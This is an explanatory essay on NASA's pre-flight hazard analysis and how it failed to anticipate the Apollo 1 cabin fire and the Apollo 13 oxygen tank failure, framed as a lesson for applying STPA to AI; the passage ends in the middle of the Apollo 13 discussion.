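# What hazard analysis missed before Apollo 1, Apollo 13, Challenger and Columbia, and whether STPA for AI misses the same things

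## What did hazard analysis in NASA's crewed programmes consist of?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search, done before a machine operates, for the ways it could kill people or destroy itself, the causes of each, and the controls on them. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to death, injury or loss of the vehicle if conditions turn bad. Fuel vapour in a closed bay, for example, is a hazard because a spark could make it explode. NASA did this analysis formally for Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and on a larger scale for the space shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011.

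NASA still lost three crews and nearly lost a fourth. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in their capsule during a ground test. In April 1970 an oxygen tank failed on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. The shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke apart on its way home in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. Investigators of all four accidents recorded in detail what NASA had analysed beforehand, so we can compare that analysis with what happened. The comparison is also relevant to newer methods such as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed to find what older methods miss and which engineers now apply to AI systems.

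### Working up from parts and down from accidents

NASA relied most on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists each component and each way it can fail, then traces what that failure would do to the subsystem, the vehicle and the crew, and writes down the worst result. Suppose two valves, side by side, feed propellant to the engine that brings a crew home, and the engine can run on either one. The row for one valve might read as follows (an illustration, not a NASA record):

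| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Part | Propellant valve A, one of two side by side |
| Failure mode | Stays closed when commanded open |
| Possible causes | Broken solenoid, dirt in the mechanism, no electrical power |
| Immediate effect | None on the engine, which draws propellant through valve B |
| Worst effect | If valve B also stays closed, the engine cannot fire and the crew cannot return |
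| Criticality | 1R |
| Controls | Filter upstream; separate power supply for each valve; test of each valve on its own before flight |

The same valve needs another row for sticking open. The side-by-side arrangement provides a backup if one valve sticks closed, but it makes losing propellant more likely, because a leak through either valve is enough to waste it.

The criticality entry is a grade for the worst effect. The shuttle's categories appear in the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an outside audit that followed the 1986 accident:

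| Category | Worst effect of the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, if the backup fails too |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | Loss of the mission, if the backup fails too |
| 3 | Anything less |

These grades rank severity but not likelihood. Before the Challenger accident, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred in flight on the orbiters, the shuttle's winged crew vehicles, and none had led to the worst effect listed for it. Shuttle managers also did not directly use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines failure probabilities to estimate the chance of a loss.

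Analysts can also work backwards from an unwanted event by building a fault tree. They write the event at the top, say "return engine does not fire", and trace the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining them with "and" or "or". Propellant fails to reach the engine if valve A *and* valve B stay closed. Valve A stays closed if its solenoid breaks *or* its power fails. If one power line feeds both valves, its failure appears on both branches, so a single fault can keep both closed. Someone filling in FMEA rows valve by valve can easily overlook that. Apollo's safety staff drew fault trees for their most complex systems, and the shuttle programme reserved them for selected critical areas.

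### Critical items, waivers and accepted risks

Every shuttle item in the top four categories went on the Critical Items List. These items fell short of NASA rules such as the requirements that subsystems, with some exceptions, be at least fail-safe and that technicians and crews be able to check the state of a backup. An item with a working backup could still be listed if nobody could readily check the backup in flight or if one failure could disable both.

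NASA then had to redesign the item or grant a waiver, which is formal permission to fly although a requirement is not met. For a waiver, engineers wrote a "retention rationale" that set out the design, tests, inspections, failure history and experience in use. The National Research Council reproduced a sheet for the orbiter's main landing gear strut. The orbiter has two struts, and neither has a backup. If one broke on landing, the vehicle would probably be lost, so the failure is graded 1. The rationale cites a design load of 207,000 pounds at a sink rate of 9.6 feet per second, fatigue tests and visual inspection between flights. It also records that a nut failed in drop tests and that the manufacturer redesigned it in steel. The sheet gives reasons to think a strut is unlikely to break, but nothing on it removes the possibility.

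FMEA covers hardware failures. NASA's hazard analysis also covered the environment, the mission's activities and the interfaces between crew and machine. Safety staff described each hazard in a hazard report, with its causes and controls. NASA called a hazard "eliminated" once engineers had removed its source, and "controlled" once they had dealt with it through a design change, a warning device, a procedure or an operating limit. Any hazard they could not feasibly eliminate or control became an accepted risk, which management formally agreed to fly with.

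### Apollo before and after the fire

Little of this was in place when Apollo 1 burned. A February 1962 contract gave General Electric a role in assessing reliability, according to the history *Apollo Integration*. By July 1965, NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) listed the most critical single-point failures for an early uncrewed flight, meaning parts whose failure alone would cause the loss of a stage or the mission. About half of them involved propulsion, and half of those were valves.

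According to the same report, the command and service modules, which made up the main spacecraft, had completed 42 per cent of the design-phase reliability requirements for the lunar landing mission. The goal for crew safety was a probability of 0.999, while the reliabilities that NASA's centres and contractors had so far allotted to the stages and modules worked out at 0.96. In August 1966, five months before the fire, NASA issued its *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* for Apollo, a guide to finding the hardware items that contributed most to unreliability and crew safety problems.

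The safety organisation behind this paperwork was weak. Rice's *Apollo Experience Report* (1975), a review of safety work at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, describes a Flight Safety Office with a small staff and an advisory role. This had been enough for the earlier, smaller Mercury and Gemini programmes, because the people involved knew one another and had a broad view of the whole. Apollo brought many new staff, frequent reorganisations and more and more test failures, but the office did not grow to match. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also describes NASA's safety effort in these years as a "loose federation" run by contractors and project offices.

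After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress created an outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and required NASA to set up separate safety and reliability offices at headquarters and at the centres for human spaceflight. NASA's Houston centre gathered most of its safety groups into one office under the centre's director and, late in 1967, hired experienced safety engineers on contract. The new office had to examine every phase of each mission for hazards, and every ground activity involving a flight crew, including tests and training. The main contractors strengthened their own safety offices. Houston did not ask subcontractors to do the same, because it thought responsibility should rest with the firms receiving their work.

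From then on, each mission had its own analysis. Before the first Apollo spacewalk, on Apollo 9, the office listed ten Criticality 1 hazards, including a collision that might rupture the suit, and judged each one improbable after a long written argument. For the first walk on the Moon it listed eleven, including the chance that lunar material would ignite in the cabin's oxygen. From Apollo 7 onwards, analysts also checked every spacecraft for "sneak circuits", hidden electrical paths that can trigger an unwanted function, or block a wanted one, even when no component has failed.

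The results went to the Flight Readiness Review, the meeting where managers decided whether a mission could go ahead. The Apollo 16 assessment, which Rice excerpts, covers 22 concerns. One arose from the previous flight, when a main parachute collapsed at 6,000 feet. Investigators thought the most probable cause was that raw fuel, still burning as the capsule dumped its leftover propellant, had overheated the parachute lines. NASA changed the connecting links, altered the propellant load and decided to land with the tanks still under pressure, and the safety office closed the concern. The office concluded overall that nothing it had found should hold up the flight.

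Apollo 13 went through the same process. Kilgore, Ginter, Mead and colleagues' *Report of Project Management Panel* (1970), written for the accident investigation, traces the paperwork through NASA, the spacecraft's builder North American Rockwell and the tank's builder Beech Aircraft. It identifies a 1968 summary of single-point failures and a System Safety Assessment of 19 February 1970, two months before launch, which recorded no open safety item that should stop the mission.

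### The shuttle's larger system

The division of labour was clearer by the shuttle's time. The contractor for each major element, such as the orbiter or the main engines, carried out the FMEA, and NASA's project engineers were primarily responsible for it and for the case for keeping each critical item. The reasoning was that people who design a unit, test it and inspect it after flight are best placed to foresee how it might fail. The National Research Council observed that few of them had formal training in safety engineering. Safety divisions at the NASA centres wrote the hazard analyses, drawing on the FMEAs, design reviews, crew procedures and reports of flight anomalies (behaviour outside what the design predicts or allows). A separate office examined how a failure in one element could affect neighbouring elements.

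A project-level board at the centre then reviewed each critical item and sent it up to the programme's control boards, which decided whether to grant the waiver. For every flight, safety staff also compiled a Mission Safety Assessment, a single account of the hazards from preparation to landing. By 1987, the procedure required the waiver decisions, hazard reports and Mission Safety Assessment to be ready three months before launch for the boards that judged readiness. By 2003, the headquarters safety office also signed the certificate of flight readiness.

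The shuttle had 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items at the time of the Challenger accident, and NASA's estimate had risen to 4,686 by November 1987. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Critical Items List had 5,396 entries when Columbia was lost, 4,222 of them Criticality 1 or 1R. Of those, 3,233 flew on waivers, and more than 36 per cent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. From 2001 the programme no longer required Boeing, the contractor that did the hazard analysis, to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, and Boeing analysed only subsystems.

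### Why no list of hazards can be shown to be complete

NASA's hazard analysis was large and formal by 1970 and much larger by 1986, but it was never exhaustive. *Reliability and Training*, part of a reference text on the Apollo spacecraft, uses the word "exhaustive" for testing. The command and service modules had about two million functional parts and 587,500 inspection points. An organisation can work through a list of that kind to the end, but a list of hazards has no definite end.

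One reason is that the length of the list depends on rules the analysts set in advance. The US military's standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, describes a procedure that documents probable failures only "within specified ground rules". The shuttle's count of critical items nearly doubled after Challenger, largely because NASA changed such rules and reanalysed the vehicle. The new rules took the FMEA down to individual components, even where several identical ones did the same job, and included pressure vessels, which the old rules had left out. In the main engine's turbomachinery alone, the number of Criticality 1 and 1R items rose from 8 to 67. The new rules still left out software. They also left out the vehicle's primary structure, because engineers believed it had an adequate margin of strength.

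Combinations of failures are a harder problem. Two million parts make about two trillion pairs, not counting groups of three or parts that can fail in several ways, so analysts have to choose which combinations to study. For the shuttle, NASA assessed certain multiple and cascading failures in a one-time exercise that ended in 1978, and its contractor revisited it only after Challenger. The great majority of the analysis considered failures one at a time.

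Some hazards involve no broken part. *What Made Apollo a Success*, a NASA account on the site of the NASA Office of Logic Design, gives examples of the failure modes that the integrated safety analyses considered: structural failures, ruptures, fuel leaks, failed hoses, electrical faults and failed fasteners. All of these are things that break. An engineer can check a list of such failures against the drawings, but no drawing shows every way in which sound parts, people and surroundings might combine to do harm, so a list of those hazards can't be checked in the same way.

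Safe flights cannot prove that a hazard list is complete either. Rice judged in 1975 that, except for the Apollo 1 fire "and perhaps the Apollo 13 mission", NASA had adequately identified its hazards and properly resolved them. That judgement must have rested largely on the safe return of the other crews. But a hazard that causes harm only in unusual conditions can stay off the list through many flights, and a safe return shows only that those conditions did not arise, or did not last, on that flight.

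### Four questions for each accident

Saying that "the analysis missed it" explains little, because every list of hazards has gaps. It could mean that nobody had thought of the danger, or that a signed document described it and the flight went ahead anyway. The two cases need almost entirely different remedies, and four questions distinguish them.

1. Had analysts named the hazard in a formal document, such as an FMEA row, a hazard report or a mission assessment? If they had, more searching would not have helped, and the trouble lies in what people did with the finding.
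2. Who already knew the mechanism? A contractor's engineer, a test laboratory or an earlier programme may have understood it perfectly well, with no route from that knowledge into the analysis.
3. Which control or assumption did managers rely on? Every accepted risk and every waiver rests on one, whether it is a backup, a test result, a procedure or a belief about how bad the damage could get.
4. How did that control or assumption fail? One event may have disabled the backup along with the part it protected, or the assumption may have held for an earlier design and stopped holding when somebody changed a voltage, a supplier or a procedure.

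## Why was the Apollo 1 ground test not classed as hazardous?

On 27 January 1967, a few weeks before their planned launch, the crew of Apollo 1, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, rehearsed a countdown in their command module at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The module stood on top of its rocket on the launch pad, and the rocket's tanks were empty. Engineers called the rehearsal a "plugs-out" test because it included disconnecting the cables that joined the vehicle to the ground. They wanted conditions as close to flight as practical, so the crew wore pressure suits, technicians sealed the hatch, and pure oxygen filled the cabin at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), about 2 psi above the pressure outside.

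At 6.31 p.m. one of the crew reported a fire. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) reports that the cabin burst about 15 seconds later, and that within about 25 seconds the fire had consumed all the oxygen. The astronauts died from breathing toxic gases. The oxygen pressure in the cabin was more than five times the roughly 3 psi found in ordinary air at sea level, and many materials that are hard to light in air burn fiercely in those conditions.

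The crew could not get out in time. The innermost of the hatch's three covers opened inwards and had an effective area of 1,200 square inches, so even the 2 psi of excess pressure in the cabin before the fire held it shut with a force of about 2,400 pounds. The fire raised the pressure further. A relief valve could vent the cabin in about 18 seconds in normal conditions, but it would have made no noticeable difference in a fire. Technicians outside got the hatch open nearly five minutes after the first report of the fire.

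The same day, NASA set up the Apollo 204 Review Board, named after the mission's designation. It had eight members, six of them from NASA, and 21 specialist panels. NASA published *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* in April 1967. The board never identified the ignition source for certain, but thought the most probable one was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin, where power wiring ran to the equipment that controlled the cabin's atmosphere.

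Under finding 2 of NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the board noted many kinds of combustible material next to possible ignition sources, in pure oxygen at 16.7 psi, and called the test conditions "extremely hazardous". Under finding 5, it noted that the organisations responsible for planning, running and safeguarding the test had not identified it as hazardous.

### How Kennedy sorted its tests

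North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, wrote an outline of every test planned for the vehicle at Kennedy. Its safety office then listed the tests it considered hazardous, following guidelines in Kennedy's safety instruction. The safety offices of Kennedy and the neighbouring Air Force range reviewed the outline and the list, and named the procedures they wanted to approve.

From then on, the safety offices saw only the procedures they had named. An engineer at North American wrote each procedure and was responsible for noting any hazards in it. NASA's panel on emergency provisions found the instructions for noting hazards completely general and vague in many places.

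After the fire, the chief of Kennedy's safety office listed the work that had counted as hazardous: loading propellants, pressure tests, work with pyrotechnics, handling radioactive or toxic materials, and operations with hazardous gases. An engineer can recognise these kinds of work from an outline. The plugs-out test did not look like any of them. Nobody was loading propellant, and technicians had short-circuited the explosive devices so they could not fire. The cabin gas was the same one astronauts had breathed on every American spaceflight.

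The classification also carried over from an earlier test. Kennedy's safety office had reviewed a plugs-out procedure once before, for spacecraft 009, which flew without a crew in 1966, and had classed it as non-hazardous. The office reviewed later procedures of the same type only if someone had changed them in a way that made them hazardous.

According to NASA's panel on test procedures, engineers defined the test in preliminary form in July 1966 and added a practice emergency escape by the crew in September. In November they decided to run it with the hatch closed, and the cabin was to hold oxygen. The safety office never received the new version. The rule required a new review when a change introduced a hazard, so it depended on the people applying it to notice the hazard.

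Haste does not explain this. The panel judged that engineers had made these changes early enough to work them into the procedure, and that the technical review was adequate. A 209-page revision came out at 5.30 p.m. the day before the test, too late for staff to become familiar with it, but the board concluded that it had not contributed to the accident.

Staff in Houston were unlikely to catch the omission. The Manned Spacecraft Center there, which managed the spacecraft and trained the astronauts, had no formal duty to review the safety of Kennedy's procedures. Its flight crew directorate did not have to approve even the procedures that involved astronauts.

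Some people had seen that the criteria were weak. A working group on emergency escape from the pad first met in November 1965, and its minutes record a need to define what made a condition hazardous. The group put the question off to its next meeting. After the fire, the panel on emergency provisions found that the criteria for hazardous tests were still incomplete.

### What the label would have brought

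A test on the hazardous list could not start until Kennedy's safety office had approved the procedure in writing. Because the Apollo 1 test was not on the list, no fire or medical crew was on standby at the pad and the technicians had no special protective clothing. The trained rescue team and its heavy-duty tool for removing hatches were also absent. The team was due to arrive after the test, for the practice escape.

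The technicians who fought the fire had removed hatches many times, but never as an emergency drill. Of the 80 gas masks on the spacecraft's work levels, 76 were designed for propellant vapours and were unsuitable for dense smoke. The first firemen reached the spacecraft about nine minutes after the alarm, and the first doctor about twelve. The written test procedure had two pages of emergency instructions, both about shutting off electrical power. NASA recorded that when safety staff later monitored the dismantling and testing of the burnt vehicle, they checked that protective equipment and fire and medical support were in place and that only essential staff were present.

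Better preparation at the pad would probably not have saved the crew. Opening the three hatch covers took at least 40 seconds from inside or 70 from outside, even in ideal conditions with the cabin pressure already released. The panel on emergency provisions doubted that any amount of preparation would have prevented injury before the crew could get out.

Classifying the test as hazardous could have helped more before it began, by putting the procedure in front of people with the authority to stop it. According to *Moonport*, a history of Apollo's launch facilities, Kennedy's safety office regarded the missed classification as the key to the whole board report. But reviewers might not have objected, because the same cabin had already spent six and a quarter hours filled with oxygen above sea-level pressure during altitude chamber tests, two and a half times as long as on the day of the fire,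 without incident.

### The condition of the spacecraft

In Finding 10, the board reported deficiencies in the design, manufacture, installation and quality control of the electrical wiring. Corrosive, combustible coolant leaked persistently at soldered joints. Components of the system that controlled the cabin's atmosphere had failed and been replaced many times. The design included no fire protection, so the crew had no fire detector or extinguisher, and they could not smell smoke with their visors closed.

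Finding 11 covers how design changes and pre-test work were tracked. North American had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, which are instructions to change the design, when it delivered the spacecraft to Kennedy in August 1966. Engineers released another 623 after delivery, and 22 of the most recent were missing from the configuration records when the fire broke out. Staff had also not completed or signed the list of work required before the test. They agreed orally to go ahead because new items had made the written list out of date.

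These figures show how hard it was to say exactly what was in the cabin, which matters when safety depends on keeping flammable materials away from sparks. They do not show that any particular change started the fire.

The records on materials were worse. A draft report on flight readiness, about 60 per cent complete at the time of the fire, covered some 1,300 non-metallic materials in the command module. About 350 met the acceptance criteria, 300 did not, and 650 had no status. Nobody could readily say where most of them were or how much there was, because finding out would have meant going through the drawings, which North American had no plans to do. A separate readiness report by North American listed a polyurethane foam that had failed its flammability test in oxygen. Preliminary copies of that report had reached Houston two days before the fire.

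### Why the cabin held pure oxygen

Engineers had serious reasons for choosing pure oxygen. In space the cabin ran at 5 psi, and pure oxygen at that pressure supplies the lungs with at least as much oxygen as air does at sea level. Adding nitrogen would have required equipment to measure and control the mixture, and an error could have left the crew short of oxygen without their noticing. Nitrogen also dissolves in the blood, and if cabin pressure drops quickly it can form bubbles and cause the bends, the illness that affects divers who surface too fast. The Mercury and Gemini programmes had used pure oxygen successfully in flight and in testing.

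The other features that trapped the crew also came from choices between risks. Mercury and Gemini had a hatch that opened quickly, but NASA judged that the danger of such a hatch opening by accident in space was greater than the danger of a slow exit. An extinguisher could have filled the cabin with toxic fumes. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences accepted that NASA had not left out the quick-opening hatch and the extinguisher through neglect.

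The case for pure oxygen was much weaker on the ground than in flight. The pressure during the test was more than three times the pressure in orbit, so flights at 5 psi provided little evidence of how fast a fire would spread on the ground. The crew also could not put out a fire by opening the cabin to a vacuum. NASA kept pure oxygen for flight, but in April 1968 it ordered a mixture of 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen for prelaunch checkout and for tests with people in chambers, according to the chronology *The Apollo Spacecraft*.

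### Who had warned of fire

In 1964 Emmanuel Roth of the Lovelace Foundation, a medical research body, surveyed the literature on cabin atmospheres for NASA. He warned that natural fabrics and most synthetics, including materials sold as flame-proof, would burn violently in the command module's oxygen, and he advised against using combustibles. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, wrote in a professional journal that the danger of fire was especially great on the launch pad and that nobody had a method of fighting a fire in pure oxygen. *Moonport* describes both warnings, along with oxygen fires at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas, at a Navy diving unit in Washington, and in three successive years at AiResearch, which tested Apollo's environmental control equipment.

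Other criticisms from this period, often mentioned alongside these, were about different problems. In December 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, sent North American a severe review of its management, covering delays, costs and technical defects. NASA later testified that the review's findings had no connection with the accident. Two senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, were less sure, since the spacecraft had been on the production line during the review and some of the board's criticisms resembled those of Phillips. The astronauts had also asked for a new hatch, mainly to make it easier to get out for spacewalks and at the end of a flight.

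Roth's and Hendel's warnings applied directly to the test, but Kennedy's screening had no step that linked them to it. The warnings concerned the choice of atmosphere and materials, which the spacecraft's designers handled. Engineers in Florida wrote test procedures using earlier procedures and a list of hazardous operations, neither of which referred to research on cabin fires. The warnings had evidently not changed what people at the pad expected either. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board, said that "none of us" had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft.

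The Senate committee asked why hundreds of highly trained people had overlooked the danger and found no adequate explanation. NASA officials told the committee that a fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and that they believed they had removed every source of ignition. The committee concluded that years of successful testing in pure oxygen had led to overconfidence.

### The four questions

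No document described a fire inside the sealed cabin during a ground test. Records on materials mentioned flammability, and the crew's checklist covered fire or smoke in flight, but its instructions did not suit a fire on the ground. The manual for escape from the pad dealt mainly with dangers outside the spacecraft, and only during the last 30 minutes of a countdown. The analysis did not cover the test in which the crew died, so this is a boundary gap.

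Before the Apollo 1 fire, different people understood different parts of the danger. Roth and Hendel understood how a fire would behave, and the safety engineers who had dealt with earlier oxygen fires had seen it. Bellcomm, a company that did systems studies for NASA, had been examining how long the cabin would take to vent on the pad, because of concern that the crew might not be able to open the hatch quickly. Its final report, dated 20 January 1967, one week before the fire, gave venting times to help plan for emergencies in the final countdown. Bellcomm considered these results sufficient to close the matter.

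Managers relied on the mistaken belief that they had eliminated ignition sources. This one belief removed several protections at once, because it made the test look routine and made it seem reasonable to leave out an extinguisher and accept a hatch that opened slowly.

The cabin contained miles of wiring with known defects, next to leaking coolant and flammable materials, and one electrical arc was probably enough to start a fire. Earlier use of pure oxygen without a fire showed only that no spark had reached anything flammable. After the accident, NASA severely restricted combustible materials in the cabin, began work on a quick-opening hatch and classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. It also reviewed the spacecraft's other oxygen systems but overlooked the tank that later failed on Apollo 13.

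## Why was the Apollo 13 oxygen tank judged fit to fly?

The engineers who compiled Apollo 13's single-point failure summary in 1968 considered rupture of the oxygen tanks. According to the *Report of Project Management Panel*, they accepted this risk because the oxygen supply was redundant and a rupture was unlikely. They also accepted the risk that an external fire might destroy the tanks, because they had controlled the ignition sources and thought such a fire unlikely. The panel's account includes no entry for a fire inside a tank, which is what disabled Apollo 13.

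The two oxygen tanks were in the service module, the section behind the crew's capsule that carried the main engine and most of the supplies. Each could hold 320 pounds of oxygen at about 900 psi. The crew breathed this oxygen, and three fuel cells combined it with hydrogen to generate electricity. Because there were two tanks, losing one was not supposed to leave the astronauts without power or air.

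Later reviews, which NASA's Apollo 13 Review Board traced after the accident, left the 1968 judgement in place. In May 1969, before the spacecraft left the North American Rockwell factory in Downey, California, NASA's reliability staff reported that they had reviewed all known single-point failures and found them acceptable. The Flight Readiness Review early in 1970 agreed. Its safety assessment listed four risks unique to the mission: steering a spent rocket stage into the Moon, making a descent manoeuvre with the two spacecraft docked, using a power drill on the surface, and testing a backpack radio in a degraded state. Tanks of essentially the same design had worked on every earlier crewed Apollo flight, so the oxygen tanks were not new to this mission. On the morning of the launch, 11 April 1970, the last daily report listed no open hardware problems.

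Edgar Cortright, who chaired the board, told Congress that investigators had run nearly 100 tests and reproduced the elements of the accident, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *The Apollo 13 Accident* (1970). The board's management panel found that staff had followed the safety procedures and called the safety assessments before each flight "thorough and timely". That verdict is hard to accept except as a statement about procedure, because staff had completed and signed the required papers for a tank that, by the board's own account, was dangerous whenever it held oxygen and had electrical power.

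### A switch for the wrong voltage

Each tank contained two heaters and two fans that stirred the contents. As the spacecraft used oxygen, the pressure fell, and the heaters restored it by warming what was left. The fan motors and their wires sat in the oxygen, where their Teflon insulation could burn. A thermostatic switch on each heater was meant to cut the current at about 80°F (27°C).

The original 1962 specification called for heaters that ran on the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. In February 1965 North American revised it to require that the heaters also run on a 65-volt ground supply at Kennedy Space Center, so that the launch team could pressurise the tanks faster. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Report of Design Panel* gives each heater's output as 77.5 watts at 28 volts and 415 watts at 65 volts, more than five times as much.

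Beech Aircraft, which built the tanks, did not ask its supplier for a different switch. The switches were rated for 30 volts direct current. They could carry the heater current at 65 volts while closed, but when a switch opens, current can arc across the gap, and at 65 volts the arc was strong enough to weld the contacts together.

This mismatch went unnoticed for five years because the switches never had to open with current flowing. On the ground, technicians had used the heaters only with fairly full tanks, and the cold oxygen kept the switches closed. In flight, a switch would have opened only if a tank was almost empty. Tanks of this series had worked in space for thousands of hours, but that didn't show whether the switches could interrupt the current.

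None of the tests provided that evidence either. Beech warmed each switch in an oven and checked that it opened and closed, but without the heater load. NASA found that neither the qualification tests of the design nor the acceptance tests of each tank required a switch to open at 65 volts. After emptying a tank, Kennedy's staff checked only that the switches stayed closed at −75°F as the tank warmed up. North American and the Houston centre did not check whether the switches suited the ground supply. Beech designed the tank in 1962 and 1963, before Houston had its formal system of design reviews. After a joint inspection of the first production article in 1966, nobody held another formal review.

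### The jarred shelf and the tank that would not empty

On 21 October 1968, the shelf that held both tanks was in the spacecraft intended for Apollo 10. Technicians at Downey were removing the shelf to modify the tanks' vacuum pumps, but they left one bolt in place by mistake. The lifting fixture raised the front of the shelf about two inches, then broke, and the shelf fell back.

The jolt mattered because of a weak joint inside the second tank. A short coupling of Teflon sleeves and metal pipe connected the tank's fill line to a tube in the quantity gauge. Even if every part was within its permitted dimensions, the coupling could be so loose that it barely connected them. The board thought this tank probably had a loose coupling that later handling had displaced, perhaps on the day the shelf fell. Engineers at Downey estimated the forces and retested the shelf for leaks, pressure and electrical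 function. They did not fill the tank with liquid oxygen, so they could not have discovered that the coupling leaked. North American then installed the shelf in the spacecraft that became Apollo 13.

In March 1970 the launch team at Kennedy rehearsed the countdown with the oxygen tanks filled. When technicians partly emptied them on 23 March, tank no. 1 fell normally to about half full, but tank no. 2 fell only to 92 per cent. A safety specialist and a reliability specialist from Kennedy monitored the first troubleshooting, whereas no safety staff had been present at the Apollo 1 test.

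Technicians normally emptied a tank by blowing oxygen gas in through its vent line, which pushed the liquid out through the fill line. With the coupling out of place, the gas could leak straight into the fill line and leave the liquid behind. On 27 March, after higher gas pressures had also failed, the team decided to boil the oxygen off. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident* reports that technicians turned on the heaters at 65 volts, and the fans about an hour and a half later. After six hours the tank was still 35 per cent full. They then began raising the pressure to about 300 psi and releasing it through the fill line, and after five cycles the tank was empty. The heaters had run for about eight hours.

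Early in that work, the switches reached their temperature limit and began to open, and the arc almost certainly welded them shut. In tests after the accident, parts of the heater assembly without working switches reached about 1,000°F (540°C). The fan wires ran close to the heaters, and heat like that cracks Teflon insulation and can destroy it.

Kennedy's staff had two ways of noticing that the switches had not opened. The tank's temperature reading went off the top of its scale, a sign that the switches should have opened, but nobody recognised what it meant. Staff also didn't check the switches with the ammeter on the heater control panel, which would have shown that current was still flowing.

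The engineers who improvised this procedure followed the rules for changing procedures. They obtained the agreement of the responsible engineers at Kennedy and were not required to consult the specialists at Downey or Houston. The heating stayed within Houston's test specification, which allowed 65 to 85 volts and 9 to 17 amperes and set no time limit. The launch staff assumed that the switches would prevent overheating, and the people who had prepared the specification did not know that the switches would fail to do so.

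### The decision to keep the tank

Replacing the shelf on the launch pad would have taken at least 45 hours and might have damaged nearby equipment. On 30 March, 12 days before the launch, technicians tested whether the tank could be filled. It filled to about 20 per cent without difficulty, but they again needed the heaters and pressure cycles to empty it. Managers reasoned that a leak in the fill line would do no harm in flight if the tank could be filled beforehand.

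Houston drew up a checklist of seven items to settle before deciding, none of which mentioned the heaters. The list covered the normal and abnormal emptying procedures, the hazards of a loose fill tube, whether loose tolerances could explain the trouble, whether X-rays would help, and whether to run a filling test and dismantle a similar tank.

Beech calculated and tested what would happen if a loose metal tube caused a short circuit in the quantity gauge. It found that the short would release about 7 millijoules, enough to disable the gauge but too little to do other damage. This analysis of the gauge was sound, but the danger was in the fan wiring, where a short circuit could release 10 to 20 joules, more than a thousand times as much.

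The two managers leading the inquiry, Kennedy's director of launch operations and Houston's manager for the Apollo spacecraft, lacked two important facts. Neither knew that the shelf had fallen, and neither knew that the heaters had run for eight hours. They were also wrong about two others:

- They thought that Beech had emptied the tank by a different method in 1967. The last part of Beech's procedure was in fact similar, so Beech's success pointed to a change inside the tank since then.
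- They thought that a tank in a test spacecraft had shown the same fault. Engineers dismantled that tank, found a loose fill tube, and took it as confirmation of their explanation. Investigators later concluded that the tank had probably emptied normally.

The missing facts were on file or known to somebody. Downey had a discrepancy report on the shelf, and key people there knew about both the fall and the long heating. But managers did not normally re-examine a part's history once it had passed its tests. The board's management panel said equipment was either flightworthy or not, with no "gray area". Much of the discussion took place by telephone, and people relied on memory instead of confirming the details in writing.

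The managers involved said that the two missing facts could have changed the decision, but the management panel considered it highly speculative to say whether they would have. The people at Downey who had both facts saw no reason to object, which suggests that the facts alone were not enough. Nobody at Downey, Houston or Kennedy knew that the switches could not protect the tank. The board was much more certain that officials would have replaced the tank if they had known that the heaters had run for so long with failed switches.

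### From a short circuit to the loss of both tanks

James Lovell, John Swigert and Fred Haise were almost 47 hours into the flight when the quantity gauge in tank no. 2 failed, most likely because of a short circuit. Nothing else seemed to go wrong, which fitted Beech's analysis. About nine hours later, Houston asked the crew to run the fans. Controllers wanted to stir the oxygen in both tanks and compare the readings, according to Anderson's *A Case Study of the Failure on Apollo 13*, a later NASA retelling.

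The fans in tank no. 2 came on 55 hours, 53 minutes and 20 seconds into the flight. Less than three seconds later the current jumped, most probably because damaged wires had short-circuited and an arc had ignited their insulation. The fan circuits had one-ampere fuses, but tests showed that such fuses let through enough energy to start a fire. The pressure began to rise 13 seconds after the jump in current. An alarm should have alerted the crew, but a warning of low hydrogen pressure was already active and blocked it. The board judged that nobody could have saved the tank by then.

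About a minute and a half after the fans started, the tank or the tube carrying its wires gave way. High-pressure oxygen rushed into the compartment and blew off an outer panel of the service module.

Tank no. 1 stood beside tank no. 2 on the same shelf. Their pressure gauges and relief valves shared one module, and their supply lines met in another on the way to the fuel cells. Investigators could not establish exactly how the failure of tank no. 2 damaged tank no. 1, but they presumed that the shock had broken a line or made a valve leak. Tank no. 1 lost pressure for about 130 minutes, until it could no longer feed a fuel cell. The shock had also closed the oxygen valves to two of the three fuel cells, and those cells stopped within about three minutes. The crew had no warning that the valves had closed, because the indicators showed a closed oxygen valve only if the matching hydrogen valve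 had closed too.

The 1968 argument depended heavily on the two tanks failing independently, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each tank has a one in 1,000 chance of rupturing on a flight. If the ruptures are independent, the chance of losing both tanks is one in a million. If the rupture of either tank always disables the other, the chance is about one in 500, which is worse than with a single tank.

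### The oxygen review after the Apollo 1 fire

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA looked for fire hazards in the oxygen storage system. In April 1967 it ordered North American to identify and control combustible non-metallic materials, and in 1969 it told the company to document those in that system. The company did so, and every material met the requirements.

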